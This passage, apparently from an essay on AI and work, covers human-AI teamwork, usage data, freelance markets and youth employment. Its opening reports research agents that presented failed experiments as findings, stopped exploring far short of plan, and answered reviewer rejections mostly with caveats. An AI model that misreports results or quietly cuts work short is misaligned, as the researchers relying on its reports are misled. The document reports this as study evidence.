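The agents did all the engineering. They set up the hardware, fixed crashes and ran hundreds of experiments, although 9 of 11 collaborators who made predictions had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Their first ideas were similar to the original authors' ideas, but they tested them on small sets of data, dropped them too soon, and presented the failures as findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both spent less than half of their running budget. When their own AI reviewer repeatedly rejected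 their papers, they kept working on them, mostly by adding caveats.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness and saw nearly all the same failures, but they haven't yet published results for newer models. Still, the result illustrates how one system can be a substitute and an assistant in the same project. The agents could have replaced a research engineer carrying out somebody else's plan, but whoever made the plan would still have had to notice that it wasn't working.

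### When a team beats its better member

A researcher working with an AI agent might do better than either would alone. Chess players tried this kind of partnership long before language models existed. After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. In a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and computers, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machine mattered more than the strength of either partner.

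This advantage didn't last. Overruling the engine helps only if the person is right more often than the engine when they disagree. When engines had obvious weaknesses, such as misjudging long-term plans, a skilled player knew when to distrust them. As engines improved, the person became more likely to be the one who was wrong.

The same pattern appears outside chess. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams tended to gain when the person was the stronger partner and to lose when the AI was. Two of the experiments show the difference:

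| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who were good at identifying birds also seem to have known when to accept the AI's answer. But people who judged hotel reviews barely better than chance couldn't tell when the AI was wrong, so they made its results worse.

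The experiments predate today's agents, and most involved AI systems that made one prediction at a time. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results for teams that created something, such as a text or an image, than for teams that made a decision. Few of the experiments involved creating something, although this is now one of the main uses of AI. A writer can take one good paragraph from an AI's draft and ignore the rest, whereas someone choosing between two answers has to accept one of them.

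People can find it hard to tell whether AI is helping them. In the first half of 2025, METR ran an experiment with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI for each task. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown applies to expert programmers using early-2025 tools on familiar code, and today's agents may well have reversed it. The programmers' misjudgment of their own speed probably still matters, because many surveys of AI at work ask people how much time they save.

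### Delegation and collaboration in practice

Experiments don't show how people use AI when nobody is telling them what to do. Generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, so companies that sell it have a lot of data on how people use it. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude into automation, where the user hands over a task, and augmentation, where the user works on a task with Claude, learns from Claude or asks it to check something.

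In the first report, from February 2025, 57% of the conversations were augmentation and 43% were automation. By September, the share in which the user gave an instruction and took the result had risen from 27% to 39%. Automation was much more common among businesses that connected Claude to their own software, at 77% of their use. Much of this difference probably comes from how they use it, because when a program sends a thousand invoices to a model, no one discusses each invoice with it.

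These categories describe conversations, not jobs. Someone who asks Claude to translate a letter has delegated the translation, but that may be a small part of a job that Claude can't do. Conversely, an office may need fewer people because each of them collaborates so well with an AI. The data also come from one company's customers, and Claude itself sorts the conversations.

Programming is the best place to look for AI's effects on output, since programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity far more than the amount of software that developers released. One reason, based on the formula for checking, may be that writing code is only one stage in making a product. If testing, reviewing and deciding what to build go no faster, unreleased code will accumulate. Some of the extra code may also be for experiments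 and personal tools that nobody meant to release. In either case, counting lines of code would greatly exaggerate how much AI had changed what customers get.

### The market for small freelance jobs

Substitution should appear in freelance work earlier than in ordinary employment, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer can stop posting jobs without having to dismiss anyone.

Upwork's managers told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less, according to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Vollna, a company that tracks job postings on Upwork, counted over 2.2 million in 2025 and found declines in 11 of 12 categories, including 32% in writing and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, postings for beginners fell 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market.

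AI also creates some work on Upwork. In the first quarter of 2026, the platform had 90% more contracts for generative AI and creative production than a year earlier, but the average contract was worth 13% less. Total spending on these contracts therefore rose by about 65% (1.9 × 0.87 = 1.65), as happens when demand responds strongly to a lower price. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more work than others, which can be true even while their average value falls. OpenAI and Upwork both have an interest in showing that AI is good for freelancers.

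The falls in writing and translation are consistent with substitution, since language models do these tasks well. But a 19% fall across the whole market suggests there may be other causes too, such as a weak economy or clients moving to other platforms. The data on postings also don't show whether a client now uses AI, has given the work to an employee or no longer wants it done. A survey of clients who had stopped posting would help to separate these explanations.

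### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence about ordinary jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025). They used records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of American workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could affect, with software development and customer service near the top, and tracked employment in each age group from ChatGPT's release in late 2022 to mid-2025.

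Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to workers of the same age in less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady and in many cases grew. The fall was concentrated in occupations where Anthropic's data show that people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and there was little sign of it where people mostly use AI to augment their own work. One would expect this if AI can do the textbook tasks that companies give to beginners but not those that depend on years of experience.

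Other changes around the end of 2022 might explain the result. Interest rates had risen sharply, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm, so a firm that cut all its jobs equally couldn't produce the result. Remote work is another possible explanation. People can often do the jobs most exposed to AI from home, and employers may have become reluctant to hire beginners because they are hard to train at a distance. The pattern remained when the researchers left out technology firms and occupations that people can do remotely, which counts against both explanations but doesn't rule them out.

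Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found almost no effect in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Although many of the workers were using chatbots, they could rule out average effects of more than 1% up to 2024. These results conflict less than they seem to, because an average over all workers can hide a fall among the youngest, and employers can dismiss people more easily in the United States than in most of Europe. Companies can also stop hiring without changing anything for the people they already employ.

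The American study's data end in mid-2025, when the best agents could complete about one freelance project in forty. If AI caused the fall in young people's employment, it did so without being able to do anyone's whole job. That is quite possible, since a team whose senior members each get a little more done may not need to replace a junior who leaves. But it means the employment figures can't be used to work out how capable the systems are.

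### What slow effects on jobs can show

AI has clearly replaced people at particular tasks, such as ordinary translation and simple illustration, and has probably made it harder for beginners to get certain jobs. There is no good evidence yet that it has replaced whole occupations, the way electronic computers replaced human computers. Most of the employment data are also older than the systems people are now arguing about. Fable 5.2, for example, reached 41.3% in November 2026, so payroll records from 2025 cannot show its effects.

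The history of automation gives little support to the argument, sometimes made by critics, that many more people would have lost their jobs by now if these systems were really intelligent. Telephone switches had no intelligence but still replaced operators, although cost and organization delayed this for decades. A generally intelligent system could likewise have little effect for years if it was expensive, if companies didn't trust it, or if checking its work took most of the time it saved.

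Slow adoption is still some evidence about a system's ability. If companies have tried a system at a job and gone back to employing people, it probably couldn't do the job well enough, at least in the form they tried. Such reversals are more informative than the unemployment rate because they distinguish systems that failed from systems nobody has used.

Mazeika and colleagues suggest a better way to connect jobs with generality, which is to ask whether a machine can also do the next jobs of the people it replaces. To test this for AI, researchers would have to track the translators and illustrators who have lost work, see what they do next, and measure how long it takes before an AI can do that too.
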